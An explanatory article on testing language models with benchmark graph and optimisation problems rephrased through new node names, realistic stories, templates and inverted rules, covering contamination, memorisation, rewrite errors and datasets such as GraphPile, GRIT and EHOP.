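# Testing Language Models with Benchmark Problems Rephrased into Realistic Settings

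## What changes and what stays the same when a problem is rephrased

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with stored answers that researchers use to measure how well a language model handles some kind of task. Each question and its answer form an item, and the score is usually the share of items the model gets right. Rephrasing a benchmark means rewriting its items to change the names, setting or layout of the text while keeping the logical problem the same. For example, a question about numbered points might become one about cities or students, and any correct method would still reach the same solution. If a model solves many of the original items but fails the rephrased versions, its original score depended partly on surface wording.

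The usual reason for suspicion is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a clear case in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs from public code repositories. OpenAI used one model to question three others about the items: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some items, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only an item's identification number.

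Training data can contaminate a benchmark without containing exact copies of its test items. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination: the test item itself, a text with the same meaning in other words, and items from the same distribution, such as the other half of the same benchmark. A search for matching strings of words will catch the first but can easily miss the other two. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) counts a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The paper is concerned with cases where learning from duplicates improves performance on the rest of the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

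A model relies on memorisation when it answers correctly by recalling items or types of problem instead of working from the structure given in the question. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, compare this to a student who prepares for an exam without understanding the principles, then does well on the practised problems but fails when they are changed slightly. Memorisation differs from contamination, which means only that the test items were in the training data. A model may have seen an item in training and still work it out properly. It may also have memorised a type of problem so well that it can answer a textbook-style item that has never been published.

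### A graph as text, and four cities

A graph is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some pairs of them. An edge may have a number, called its weight. A road map with distances is a graph, and so is a list of who is friends with whom, though its edges usually have no weights. In the shortest-path task, the solver must find the route with the smallest total weight between two given nodes.

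Language models take in text, so a graph has to be described in words. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, NLGraph, with 29,370 problems across eight tasks. Its shortest-path problems give the range of node numbers, then describe each edge in one clause that names its two ends and its weight, and end with the question. A small problem in this style might read: "There are four nodes, numbered 0 to 3. A link of weight 4 joins 0 and 1; a link of weight 2 joins 0 and 2", and so on through five edges, followed by "What is the shortest route from 0 to 3?"

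| Edge | Weight | Same edge after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 4 | Paris–Lyon |
| 0–2 | 2 | Paris–Tokyo |
| 1–2 | 1 | Lyon–Tokyo |
| 1–3 | 5 | Lyon–Marseille |
| 2–3 | 8 | Tokyo–Marseille |

Four routes lead from 0 to 3 without visiting a node twice. The route 0, 1, 3 has a total weight of 4 + 5 = 9. The route 0, 2, 3 totals 2 + 8 = 10, and 0, 1, 2, 3 totals 4 + 1 + 8 = 13. The route 0, 2, 1, 3 has the lowest total, 2 + 1 + 5 = 8.

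We can now replace 0 with Paris, 1 with Lyon, 2 with Tokyo and 3 with Marseille. This table of replacements is the renaming map. The weights haven't changed, so the shortest route still has length 8, and it now runs Paris, Tokyo, Lyon, Marseille. Anyone who knows France would expect Paris, Lyon, Marseille, which has length 9. The answer depends only on the listed weights, but the city names may lead a reader to rely on geography too.

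If a model answers 9 to the renamed item, that does not by itself show that the city names misled it, because a solver who stops looking after the two-edge routes could also be tempted by 0, 1, 3 in the numbered version. Judging whether the names mattered requires the model's answers to both versions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), which compares original and paraphrased items from four well-known benchmarks across 47 models, makes the same point in the vocabulary of psychological testing, where comparing versions of a single item keeps the measured skill fixed.

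### Names, story and format

Replacing numbers with cities is only one way to change a problem's surface. A problem has three layers worth distinguishing, because a change in each can affect a model for a different reason.

Rephrasing a graph problem can change the names of its nodes. *GRAIN* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, GRIT, that writes every graph under four naming schemes. In the paper's example, an edge of weight 7 joins Node 0 and Node 1 in the canonical scheme, Server 8392 and Server 104 with random identifiers, and the places Xundral View and Knights Market with meaningful names. In the fourth, noisy scheme, one end of the edge is a garbled string that also goes by a second name. The underlying graph is the same in all four schemes, but the noisy one adds work because the reader has to notice that two labels refer to one node.

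The story is the real-life situation in which the problem appears. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) gives an example using graph colouring, the task of colouring a network's nodes with as few colours as possible so that no two linked nodes share one. The textbook version describes a network of four nodes with links 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4. In the other version, a teacher wants to split four students into as few groups as possible without putting friends together, and the friendships are 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4. Colours become groups and links become friendships, but the names barely change, since the students are still called "student 1" and "student 3".

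The four-city example can also be turned into a story, in which the weights are a parcel company's charges between its depots and the problem is to find the cheapest way to send a parcel from Paris to Marseille. Charges work better than distances here because it would be false to give the distance from Paris to Tokyo as 2 and from Paris to Lyon as 4, and a model's response might reasonably dispute this.

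Format is how the text lists the edges. In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026) divide it into the data structure and its order (a list of edges, a list of each node's neighbours, or a matrix with a cell for every pair of nodes) and the syntax, such as plain sentences, the data format JSON or Python code. They argue that changing the format can alter the amount of work a correct method has to do, whereas renaming nodes normally does not. A node's neighbours are listed together in a sorted list, but finding them in a shuffled one means reading the whole list each time or sorting it first. A matrix for the four-node example has 16 cells to record five edges, and one for 40 nodes has 1,600.

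*Talk Like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) measured how much the format of a graph affects a model's accuracy. Google's PaLM 62B, a model long since superseded, had to list the nodes connected to a given node. It was right 19.8% of the time when the graph was written as pairs of numbers, and 53.8% when each line listed one node and all its neighbours. The nodes had integer names in both formats. The second format practically contains the answer, so the difference is weak evidence of memorisation. A test of whether changing names or adding a story affects accuracy has to keep the format the same, because otherwise the format could explain the result.

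In the same work, Fatemi and colleagues show how the layers combine by describing one graph of nine nodes and eleven edges in nine ways. In one version, James and Robert are friends. Another keeps their names but says they wrote a paper together. A third is still about friendship, but the friends are Ned and Cat from *Game of Thrones*.

### The expectation under test

Yuan and colleagues have a compact notation for all this:

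x = f(G, ν, φ, T)

Here x is the question as the model receives it, G is the graph with its nodes, edges and weights, ν (nu) assigns a name to every node, φ (phi) is the wording, including any story, T is the task, and f is the function that produces the text. Format has no separate letter, so it is simplest to treat it as part of f and keep f fixed. In the running example, G is the table of five edges, T is "find the shortest route from the first node to the last", and changing the node names from numbers to cities replaces ν with a new naming, ν′.

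Write M(x) for the model's answer and ρ (rho) for the renaming map that sends 0 to Paris, 1 to Lyon and so on. A model that works from the structure should then satisfy one of two equations, depending on what the task asks for:

- for a number, such as a length: M(f(G, ν′, φ, T)) = M(f(G, ν, φ, T))
- for nodes, such as a route: M(f(G, ν′, φ, T)) = ρ(M(f(G, ν, φ, T)))

When the items in a problem are renamed, the answer should change only by the same renaming. The length stays 8, which mathematicians call invariance, and the route 0, 2, 1, 3 becomes Paris, Tokyo, Lyon, Marseille, which they call equivariance. Similarly, when a problem is given a new story, the answer should only be translated into the story's terms. Duchnowski and colleagues therefore predict that a model that reasons should solve the textbook and everyday versions about equally well.

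Many graph problems have several correct answers, so the comparison should check whether each answer is correct rather than whether the two answers match word for word. For example, if edge 0–1 had a weight of 3 instead of 4, the routes 0, 1, 3 and 0, 2, 1, 3 would both have a total weight of 8. A model could give one route in the numbered version and the other in the city version and be right both times.

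Graph neural networks process a graph as a matrix rather than as text, and their architecture guarantees both equations under any reordering of the nodes. Herbst and colleagues point out that language models have no such guarantee. Renaming the nodes of a graph produces a different string, and the model may have learned patterns in the strings. In their extreme example, the node that answers the question always has the highest number in the training data, so a model could find the answer from the numbering alone, without using the edges.

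A model is brittle when this expectation fails, meaning that its success changes because of a change that leaves the problem itself the same. Researchers in this field have also used the word more loosely. Wang and colleagues called models brittle because their average accuracy at deciding whether two nodes were connected fell from 78.40% to 54.83% when the graph was a set of long chains. This is good evidence that the models used a shortcut, probably one based on how often the text mentions a node. But Wang and colleagues changed G, so the models faced different problems. A rephrasing test keeps G and T fixed and varies only ν or φ.

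Software engineers have long used a version of this check called metamorphic testing, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a proposal by Chen for testing programs whose correct output is hard to determine. The tester runs the program on related inputs and checks the relation between the outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) states the rule that if a given relation holds between the inputs, a corresponding relation must hold between the outputs. A violation exposes a fault even if the tester doesn't know the correct output. But outputs can satisfy the relation and still be wrong, as when a model incorrectly answers 9 to both versions of the four-city problem, so benchmark studies also need the correct answers.

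### Why graph problems suit the test

Correct answers to graph problems are easy to get. A standard program (a solver) computes the shortest route exactly, and Duchnowski and colleagues used solvers to find optimal answers even for colouring and other problems that become very hard as they grow. Correct answers are harder to check in other fields. When OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified items that one of its models did not solve consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, and some of the tests rejected correct fixes. If a benchmark has such flaws, a lower score on its rephrased items could come from the grading rather than the rephrasing.

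New problems are also easy to generate. The generator that Wang and colleagues used takes a number of nodes and a probability, and puts an edge between each pair of nodes with that probability. Ten nodes make 45 pairs, which allows about 35 trillion different graphs even without weights, so a newly drawn graph is very unlikely to be in the training data. A model may still be familiar with the type of problem, since the web is full of worked shortest-path exercises in textbook language. Changing the names or the story can test for that familiarity. Logic puzzles offer some of the same advantages. Xie and colleagues built a generator and a solver for puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

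Graphs stand out mainly because one can compare the structure of two versions piece by piece. The numbered item consists of five triples, such as (0, 1, 4) and (0, 2, 2). If one extracts the triples from the city version and reverses the renaming, the two sets should be identical. This check matters because rewriting can change the graph. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLMs' Generalized Reasoning Abilities by Graph Problems*, had a language model replace node numbers with real-world names, and then needed a further step to discard items with missing or added nodes or edges. A word problem in mathematics rarely comes with such a list, so someone has to read both versions and judge whether they pose the same question. Even for graphs, matching triples don't guarantee the same task, since a parcel story could keep the same edges but ask for the fewest stops instead of the lowest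 charge.

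## Renaming the nodes with a language model

The quickest way to name the nodes of a numbered graph is to ask a language model to do it. Zhang and colleagues did this on a large scale for GraphPile, a collection of graph problems with solutions. They built it as training data rather than a test, to improve general reasoning in fairly small models by giving them a lot of graph-problem text on top of their ordinary training. They published their prompts, so anyone building a benchmark could copy the renaming step, but would also take on its weaknesses.

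### From a solved problem to a named one

The process starts with a graph problem that has numbered nodes and a worked solution. A generator draws a graph of 6 to 40 nodes, and a program designed by an expert in graph algorithms solves the problem. The program logs its steps, such as the loop 0-4-7-1-5-0 when the task is to find a cycle. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then turns the log into a readable explanation. Zhang and colleagues used a program to solve the problems because language models at the time often failed on larger graphs.

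The next step is to choose a domain to supply the names. GraphPile draws on five sources: DBLP (a computer science bibliography, with authors as nodes), OpenFlights (airports and routes), PubChemQC (molecules), a repository of social networks, and DBpedia (facts from Wikipedia). GPT-4o replaces the node numbers with names from the domain in both the problem and the worked solution, and a final prompt filters out pairs that no longer match.

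For the four-node problem from the previous section, with airports as the domain, the numbered solution might read "from 0 to 2 for 2, from 2 to 1 for 1, from 1 to 3 for 5, total 8". The renamed one should read "from Paris to Tokyo for 2, from Tokyo to Lyon for 1, from Lyon to Marseille for 5, total 8". In the first step, the digit 2 is both a node and a weight, and only the node should change. Nodes and other numbers are easy to confuse. In one of GraphPile's published examples, a count of one was replaced with the name "Bob Smith".

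One finished item from the DBLP domain, for example, lists eight authors and 19 research collaborations. The task is to find the largest group in which everyone has collaborated with everyone else (a maximum clique). The stored answer has five members: Mercedes Landete, Juan F. Monge, José L. Sainz-Pardo, Mark S. Daskin and Zuo-Jun Max Shen. Replacing Daskin and Shen with Javier Alcaraz and Alfredo Marín gives another maximum clique, so a test would have to accept either answer.

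### What the prompt leaves open

The published rephrasing prompt takes a graph described in words, a problem about it, and the name of a domain. It instructs GPT-4o to give the nodes meaningful real-world names from that domain and to output the rephrased graph and problem.

The prompt does not tell GPT-4o to return the renaming map, so anyone checking the result has to work out the map by comparing the two texts. This is easy if the edges are still in the same order and much harder if GPT-4o has rearranged them. Asking for only the map, which has four lines in the running example, would be safer because an ordinary program could then make every replacement, and GPT-4o would not have to copy any edges or weights.

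The prompt also doesn't require every node to have a different name. This matters a lot in the molecule domain, because most atoms in a typical molecule belong to a handful of elements. Six carbon atoms need labels such as "carbon 1" and "carbon 2", so the names contain numbers again. The prompt doesn't mention weights or the direction of edges either. GraphPile includes directed graphs, whose edges can represent one-way flights but not co-authorship, which is always mutual.

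It is also unclear where the names come from. The prompt supplies the name of a domain but no list of authors or airports, so GPT-4o would have to pick names from memory. Zhang and colleagues say that they also collected real graphs from the five sources, but they don't explain how they used these graphs in the rewriting. If a random graph gets the names of real researchers, the problem will contain collaborations that never happened, which may conflict with what a model has learned about the field.

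The prompt's inputs also omit the worked solution, but GraphPile contains rewritten solutions, so presumably another prompt produced them. Rewriting solutions also carries over any mistakes in the originals. One published shortest-path example gives the node range as 0 to 10, but its edges include nodes up to 21. Its worked solution lists node 16 as a neighbour of node 14, but the graph has no such edge. GPT-4o checked the solution only by comparing final answers, and this one, 23, is correct. Even a flawless renaming would preserve both mistakes. A benchmark can avoid the second by storing only the solver's answer instead of the worked solution.

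### Turning training data into a test

The renamed problems make up 743,465 of GraphPile's 2.68 million samples and about 3.2 billion of its 10.9 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. A renamed sample averages about 4,300 tokens, compared with 3,300 for a numbered sample with a worked solution. Part of this gap may come from a different mix of tasks, but names generally take up more tokens than numbers, so some extra length is hard to avoid, and it adds another difference between the two versions in a test.

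A test that compares numbered problems with their renamed versions has to record which came from which, although training doesn't require this. The test's designers have to store each pair with its graph and renaming map, then give both versions to the same model under the same conditions and score both. If the filter rejects a renamed problem, they also have to remove its numbered partner. Rewrites fail more often on large graphs, so keeping the partners would leave more hard problems in the numbered half and could hide a real gap in scores. The problems also have to be new, because GraphPile's training data includes both kinds.

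To see what the renamed problems contributed, Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, once on all of GraphPile and once without them. They did not compare a model's scores on the two versions of the problems. Without the renamed problems in training, average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.3% on graph problems and from 45.0% to 43.1% on commonsense questions. It rose from 41.8% to 41.9% on mathematics and from 9.0% to 9.1% on logic.

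The authors suggest that the renamed data helped less with mathematics and logic because those fields lack real-world scenarios. A difference of 0.1 points probably doesn't need an explanation. The logic figure averages three benchmarks, one of which has 1,000 puzzles, and three more correct answers on that benchmark would produce the difference. The explanation also doesn't fit the mathematics benchmarks well, since several consist of word problems. Zhang and colleagues print one about feeding chickens as an example.

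The drops of 1.5 and 1.9 points are larger but still weak evidence. Removing the renamed problems also removed 29% of the training text, which may by itself explain the drops. The paper gives one figure per condition and doesn't estimate how much retraining would change it. Its significance test covers a different comparison, between a Llama 3 model trained on all of GraphPile and the same model without that training. Even an average difference of 8.45 points on one mathematics benchmark was not statistically significant in that test (p = 0.52), because accuracy varied so much with the setting that controls randomness in the model's output.

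By comparison, removing the numbered problems with worked solutions lowered the graph score by nine points, to 49.8%. Both graph benchmarks use synthetic graphs, so they were unlikely to reveal a benefit specific to realistic names. At most, the ablation is weak evidence that renamed problems are slightly useful for training. It does not test whether a model that solves a numbered problem will also solve the renamed one.

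### How rewriting damages a graph

A renamed item is useful only if the rewriting preserves the graph. Dai, Wen and colleagues (2024) measured a similar skill in an early study, *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*. They generated 100 random graphs, half with 5 to 15 nodes and half with 16 to 25, and had GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, both long since superseded, rewrite each one in the same format or a different one. They counted an output as correct only if the whole graph was right.

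| Rewriting task | GPT-4, small graphs | GPT-4, larger graphs | Llama 3, small graphs | Llama 3, larger graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge list to edge list | 100% | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| Edge list to neighbour lists | 94% | 50% | 74% | 32% |
| Neighbour lists to edge list | 94% | 66% | 88% | 74% |
| Neighbour lists to neighbour lists | 100% | 100% | 94% | 90% |

Renaming normally keeps the format, so the rows where the format stays the same are the closer comparison, though renaming also requires replacing every mention of a node. With only 50 graphs in each group, differences of a few points mean little. The effect of size is clear, and much of it follows from the number of edges. The larger graphs had about 110 edges on average. If a model gets each edge wrong independently with a probability of 0.6%, it has about a 50% chance (0.994¹¹⁰) of getting all 110 right, so it would spoil about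 half of the items despite being very accurate on single edges.

Dai and colleagues print a failed output for a graph of 14 nodes and 36 edges. The model's list omits two of the edges, 1–11 and 4–9, but ends with an assurance that it includes every edge.

Models also add edges. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) found that every model whose reasoning was visible sometimes asserted a nonexistent edge when solving graph-colouring problems with eight nodes. When the nodes were numbered 0 to 7, the most common invented edge was generally 6–7. These models were solving problems, but if rewriting errors follow the same pattern, they will be most common among the names that replace the highest numbers. Shuffling the nodes before naming them would at least stop the same names from being affected every time.

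Node names can be wrong even when every edge is preserved. In *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025), models had to rebuild a graph from a text. Some changed node names slightly, writing "A" or "Proposition(a)" for "a", and GPT-4o invented extra nodes in 5 of 608 attempts. A person would overlook the capital letter, but a program that compares names exactly would count "A" as a new node. The opposite error is to give two nodes the same name. Dai and colleagues print an example from a graph of English words in which "clothing" appears twice in the list of nodes and "dress" has a link to "dress". This is probably because the underlying dictionary gives each meaning of a word its own number, and replacing the numbers with words gave different meanings the same name.

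A rewrite can also lose the direction of an edge. Dai and colleagues found that models did worse on directed graphs than on undirected ones, and suggested that the models may have trouble telling whether a relation from A to B also holds from B to A. If a rewrite turns "0 is directed to 1" into "Anna and Ben are colleagues", the relation becomes mutual and the original direction can't be recovered from the text.

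Each kind of error can change the correct answer. In the four-city problem, the stored answer is 8:

| Error in the rewrite | Shortest route after the error |
|---|---|
| Lyon–Tokyo is missing | 9 |
| An extra edge joins Paris and Marseille, with weight 6 | 6 |
| Lyon and Tokyo are both called "Lyon" | 7 |
| Lyon–Tokyo can be used only from Lyon to Tokyo | 9 |
| The weights of Paris–Lyon and Paris–Tokyo are swapped | 7 |

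A model that solves the damaged item correctly will be marked wrong because its answer won't match the stored one. Suppose rewriting has changed the correct answer to 10% of the items. A model that makes no mistakes will score 100% on the originals and 90% on the rephrased versions, a ten-point gap that isn't caused by brittleness. Some rewriting errors are harmless. For example, losing the edge between Tokyo and Marseille leaves the shortest route at 8.

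The wording of the task can also change. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) describes an audit that checks model-written rewrites for missing numbers, changed units, dropped or added conditions, and answers included in the question. Including the answer would make a rephrased item easier than the original and could hide a real gap in performance.

### How faithful recent models are

Newer models copy much more reliably than GPT-4o did, although the recent evidence comes from tasks that only resemble renaming. In the broadest of these studies, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked 19 models to edit a file and then reverse the edit, and measured how much of the original they restored. One task was to split an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense and then merge the files again. The files covered 52 kinds of document,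 including graph diagrams.

After one such round trip, GPT-4o, the model used for GraphPile's renaming, scored 45.6 out of 100, while GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8. GPT-4o's score is a good reason not to assume that GraphPile's items are accurate, but it is not an estimate of how many are faulty, because the test was mostly harder than renaming. Most of the edits involved reorganising a document, and the models were also given files on the same topic that the task did not need.

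For a benchmark, the distribution of errors matters more than the average. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the total damage came from a small number of severe failures, each of which lowered a document's score by at least ten points. Such a failure occurred in 6.5% of first round trips with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 77.2% with GPT-4o. Weaker models mostly lost content, while the strongest ones tended to keep it but introduce errors into it. Counting the nodes and edges would therefore catch many of the errors in an older model's rewrite, but it would miss a swapped weight, which is closer to the kind of mistake a newer model makes.

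In mathematics, a faulty rewrite usually reads like a normal question. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three earlier methods for rewriting problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. At least 96% of the rewritten problems were clear and complete, but the stored answers were correct for only 87% to 95% of the GSM8K rewrites and 80% to 87% of the MATH ones. Some of the methods change the numbers and so need a new answer, unlike renaming. But one method is designed to preserve the numerical relations and the calculation, and its answers were correct for only 89% of the GSM8K rewrites and 81% of the MATH ones. These figures may be slightly too low, because Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only once they had verified it.

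*TaoBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematical statements written as computer code. A model had to rewrite 150 of them using the definitions of a standard library. At least one attempt failed for 30 of the statements. Across all the failed attempts, the code did not compile in 79 cases, and the new statement was not equivalent to the old one in 154 cases.

Stories bring a further risk, because the model writing them may add details. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, had models describe small graphs of facts in prose. Recent models working from a prompt omitted and contradicted fewer facts than older models trained specially for the task. But when people checked the texts, they found problems in a similar share of cases for both groups. The older models dropped or garbled facts, while the newer ones added details that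 were not in the graph. In a shortest-path problem, an invented remark about a city's history would do little harm, but an invented direct connection between two cities would add an edge.

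## Writing the realistic version with templates and real networks

Errors like these mostly disappear if no language model does the rewriting. A person writes the sentences once, leaving gaps for names and numbers, and an ordinary program fills the gaps from the edge table. In the parcel story, one template might be "Sending a parcel between ___ and ___ costs ___ euros". The program goes through the five edges, looks up both ends of each in the renaming map and prints five sentences. It won't leave out the edge between Lyon and Tokyo, and nobody has to reconstruct the renaming map afterwards because the program takes it as an input.

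### Slot filling in GRIT

Yuan and colleagues wrote GRIT with templates to stop a language model from inventing details. Their generator creates a random graph, gives it whole-number weights from 1 to 10 if the task needs them, and discards it if some nodes can't reach the others. A solver finds the correct answer, and a program inserts the graph into one of 31 story templates, which cover six tasks.

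| Task | What to find | Stories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | The cheapest route between two nodes | 4 | Logistics costs, energy-saving robot routes |
| Travelling salesman | The shortest round trip through every node | 6 | School bus, rubbish collection |
| Graph colouring | The fewest colours that keep linked nodes different | 7 | Exam timetables, Wi-Fi channels |
| Vertex cover | The smallest set of nodes that touches every edge | 6 | Cameras at road junctions, campus patrols |
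| Breadth-first search | The order of visits when nearer nodes come first | 4 | Inspections after a disaster, drone scans |
| Centrality | The nodes that matter most to the structure | 4 | Traffic hubs, key people in a social network |

Each graph appears in two wordings, one in the language of graph theory and one as a story. Each wording appears under four naming schemes, which makes eight views of the same graph. In principle, researchers can then change the names and keep the wording, or the reverse. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the four schemes with a single edge of weight 7:

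| Naming scheme | Ends of the edge | Form of the 7 | Rest of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Node 0, Node 1 | A weight | A request for the path from 0 to 1 |
| Random IDs | Server 8392, Server 104 | Milliseconds of delay | An instruction to start from 8392 |
| Semantic | Xundral View, Knights Market | Kilometres on foot | A request for the route from Xundral View |
| Noisy | 0x9A_err, unknown_loc | "dist: 7" | A second name for 0x9A_err, and an instruction to avoid nodes marked ##@$ |

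These rows differ in wording as well as names. The edge is an abstract link in one, a computer connection in another and a walk in a third. These are short illustrations, and the wording may be more consistent in the benchmark's full items. But a similar test should keep the wording the same and change only the names. Otherwise, a difference in results between "random" and "semantic" could come from the change from servers to streets.

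The noisy example has a more serious problem, because its instruction to avoid certain nodes is a new rule. If a node on the best route is marked, the correct answer changes. If no node is marked, the model still has to read the whole list to find that out. Giving a node a second name doesn't change the graph, but it can still cause errors. Suppose the four-city item also calls Tokyo "Hub T" and uses that name only in the line about Lyon. A reader who misses the note that the two names refer to the same city sees five places, loses the route through Tokyo and Lyon, and answers 9 instead of 8, which is an error in matching names rather than in finding shortest paths.

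One advantage of random IDs over plain numbering is that nobody will mistake server 8392 for a weight between 1 and 10. The program has to check for repeats, because if it drew 40 IDs independently from the numbers 1 to 10,000, at least two nodes would share an ID in about 7.5% of graphs.

In some tasks, such as breadth-first search, renaming the nodes can change the expected answer even when the graph stays the same. The search visits a starting node, then all its neighbours, then their neighbours. To make the answer unique, Yuan and colleagues have the solver visit neighbours in numerical order (which they call lexicographical), so node 2 comes before node 10. From node 1 in the running example, the order is 1, 0, 2, 3, which the renaming map turns into Lyon, Paris, Tokyo, Marseille. A solver that visits neighbours alphabetically gets Lyon, Marseille, Paris, Tokyo, which is also a correct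 search. For such a task, the benchmark has to recompute the answer from the new names, state the required order in the item, or accept every valid order.

Xundral View comes from a longer story about a family whose younger child is ill. The nearest hospital is at Zaphrel Summit, no taxis are available, and someone has noted the walking distances between places on a map. The best route goes through Trelvon Bay and Copper Clock Square, and its length is 1 + 7 + 8 = 16. The lack of taxis doesn't affect the answer, but people often include that kind of detail in such questions. A person wrote it into the template, so it can't accidentally add an edge to the graph in one item out of fifty.

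Slot filling can still produce mistakes, but a faulty template spoils every item that uses it, so the fault is easy to find by reading a few. Bookkeeping can also go wrong. Yuan and colleagues list 360 graphs in their main test set, which should give 2,880 questions at eight views each, but they count 2,760, or eight times 345. All their test graphs are undirected, so GRIT can't test whether a model keeps track of one-way edges under new names.

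### Changing only the story

For their dataset EHOP (Everyday Hard Optimization Problems), Duchnowski and colleagues instead wrote three stories for each of three textbook problems and left the nodes numbered throughout. As in GRIT, a program fills in the edges.

For graph colouring, one story is about the teacher who has to separate friends. In another, a host plans several birthday parties so that no two former partners meet, and wants as few parties as possible. In the third, the organiser of a taekwondo tournament assigns competitors to warm-up rooms so that no one can study an opponent beforehand. Student 1, friend 1 and participant 1 stand for node 1. For the travelling salesman, the cities become daily tasks, forms of exercise or diplomats around a table, and the distances become, respectively, the time needed to switch tasks, the similarity of two activities or the political tension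 between diplomats sitting next to each other.

The third problem, the knapsack, has no graph. The solver has a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and must choose the most valuable selection whose total weight stays within a capacity. In one story, the items are orders at a lemonade stand with a limited supply. In another, they are sights in Paris, and the capacity is the time available. The Paris version multiplies every weight by ten, so a 1 kg item becomes a 10-minute visit. The capacity grows by the same factor, so the best selection stays the same. The scaling would change the answer if the solver had to give the total weight, but in EHOP the solver gives a list of items.

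Duchnowski and colleagues counted the words in each version of their problems. A textbook colouring problem has 114 words plus 7 per edge, so with 20 edges it has 254 words, compared with 286 for the student groups, 374 for the tournament and 409 for the parties. They conclude that length can't explain differences in accuracy. This is reasonable for the student groups, but the party version is 61% longer than the textbook one, so length is less well controlled there. In the knapsack problem, the lemonade story is shorter than the textbook version when there are 24 items.

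### Reversing the rule and keeping the solution

EHOP also contains an inverted version of every item, which reverses the rule and changes the data so that the solver's work on the original still gives the answer. This goes further than rephrasing, because both the task and the graph change. It is meant to catch a model that recognises a famous problem and applies its usual rule without reading the one given.

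In inverted colouring, two nodes may share a colour only if an edge joins them. To compensate, Duchnowski and colleagues replace the graph with its complement, which has an edge exactly where the original has none. One of their examples has four students and four friendships: 1–3, 1–4, 2–3 and 2–4. The teacher wants friends apart, so one group won't work. Two groups are enough because students 1 and 2 aren't friends, and neither are 3 and 4. The answer is 1, 1, 2, 2.

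Four students make six pairs, so the complement contains the two that have no edge in the original graph, 1–2 and 3–4. In the inverted story these are the friendships, and the teacher wants only friends to share a group. Students 1 and 2 can share a group, and so can 3 and 4, but all four can't because 1 and 3 aren't friends. The answer is again 1, 1, 2, 2. The two versions are equivalent for any graph and any colouring, because a pair has an edge in the complement exactly when it has none in the original.

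However, the complement of a sparse graph is dense. Nine nodes form 36 pairs, so a graph with 10 edges has a complement with 26, and the textbook wording grows from 184 words to 296. The lengths even out only if the graphs have, on average, about half of all possible edges.

The inverted knapsack calls for the least valuable selection that weighs at least a certain amount. If the weights are wᵢ and the original capacity is C, the new minimum is

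Σwᵢ − C

The example in the paper has items with weights 1, 1, 3 and 3, values 2, 2, 3 and 4, and a capacity of 1. Only item 1 or item 2 fits, and each is worth 2. The weights add up to 8, so the inverted selection must weigh at least 7. It can leave out at most one of items 1 and 2, and taking items 2, 3 and 4 gives the lowest possible value, 9. The best inverted selection always consists of the items that a best original selection leaves behind, because the total value is fixed and removing as much of it as possible minimizes what remains.

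The written answer therefore changes from "1" to "2, 3, 4", even though the solution is in a sense the same. On the dataset's project page, *EHOP*, Duchnowski and colleagues claim only that a solution to either version can be translated into a solution to the other in linear time, meaning with work proportional to the size of the problem. The two versions are equally hard for a solver, but a language model has more to add up and write down when the answer has three items.

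For the travelling salesman, the reversed task is to find the longest round trip. Each distance d becomes

m − d + s

where m is the largest distance in the problem and s is a small random number that keeps the new distances from being too uniform. In the printed example there are four cities, m is 15 and s is 4, so each new distance is 19 − d. Three different round trips are possible, not counting the same trip in the opposite direction:

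| Round trip | Original length | Inverted length |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 + 6 + 3 + 13 = 30 | 11 + 13 + 16 + 6 = 46 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 8 + 15 + 3 + 14 = 40 | 11 + 4 + 16 + 5 = 36 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 14 + 6 + 15 + 13 = 48 | 5 + 13 + 4 + 6 = 28 |

The shortest trip has become the longest. Inverting the distances always reverses the ranking, because every trip through n cities has n legs, so its inverted length is n(m + s) minus its original length.

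The formula doesn't work for shortest paths, because routes can have different numbers of edges. If the weight between Lyon and Tokyo in the running example is changed from 1 to 3, the shortest route from Paris to Marseille goes through Lyon alone and has a length of 9. After the weights are inverted with m = 8 and s = 1, that route still has a length of 9, but the longest route is the one through Tokyo and Lyon, with a length of 17. Before using inverted versions of a new task, a designer has to prove that the original best solution is still the best after inversion.

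### Sampling graphs from real networks

GRIT and EHOP both start with a random graph and then add a situation that fits it. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses real-world graphs instead. Its 10,000 problems cover ten tasks and are taken from the five sources that GraphPile uses as domains. The co-author network has 1.35 million researchers, and the airport network has 3,390 airports.

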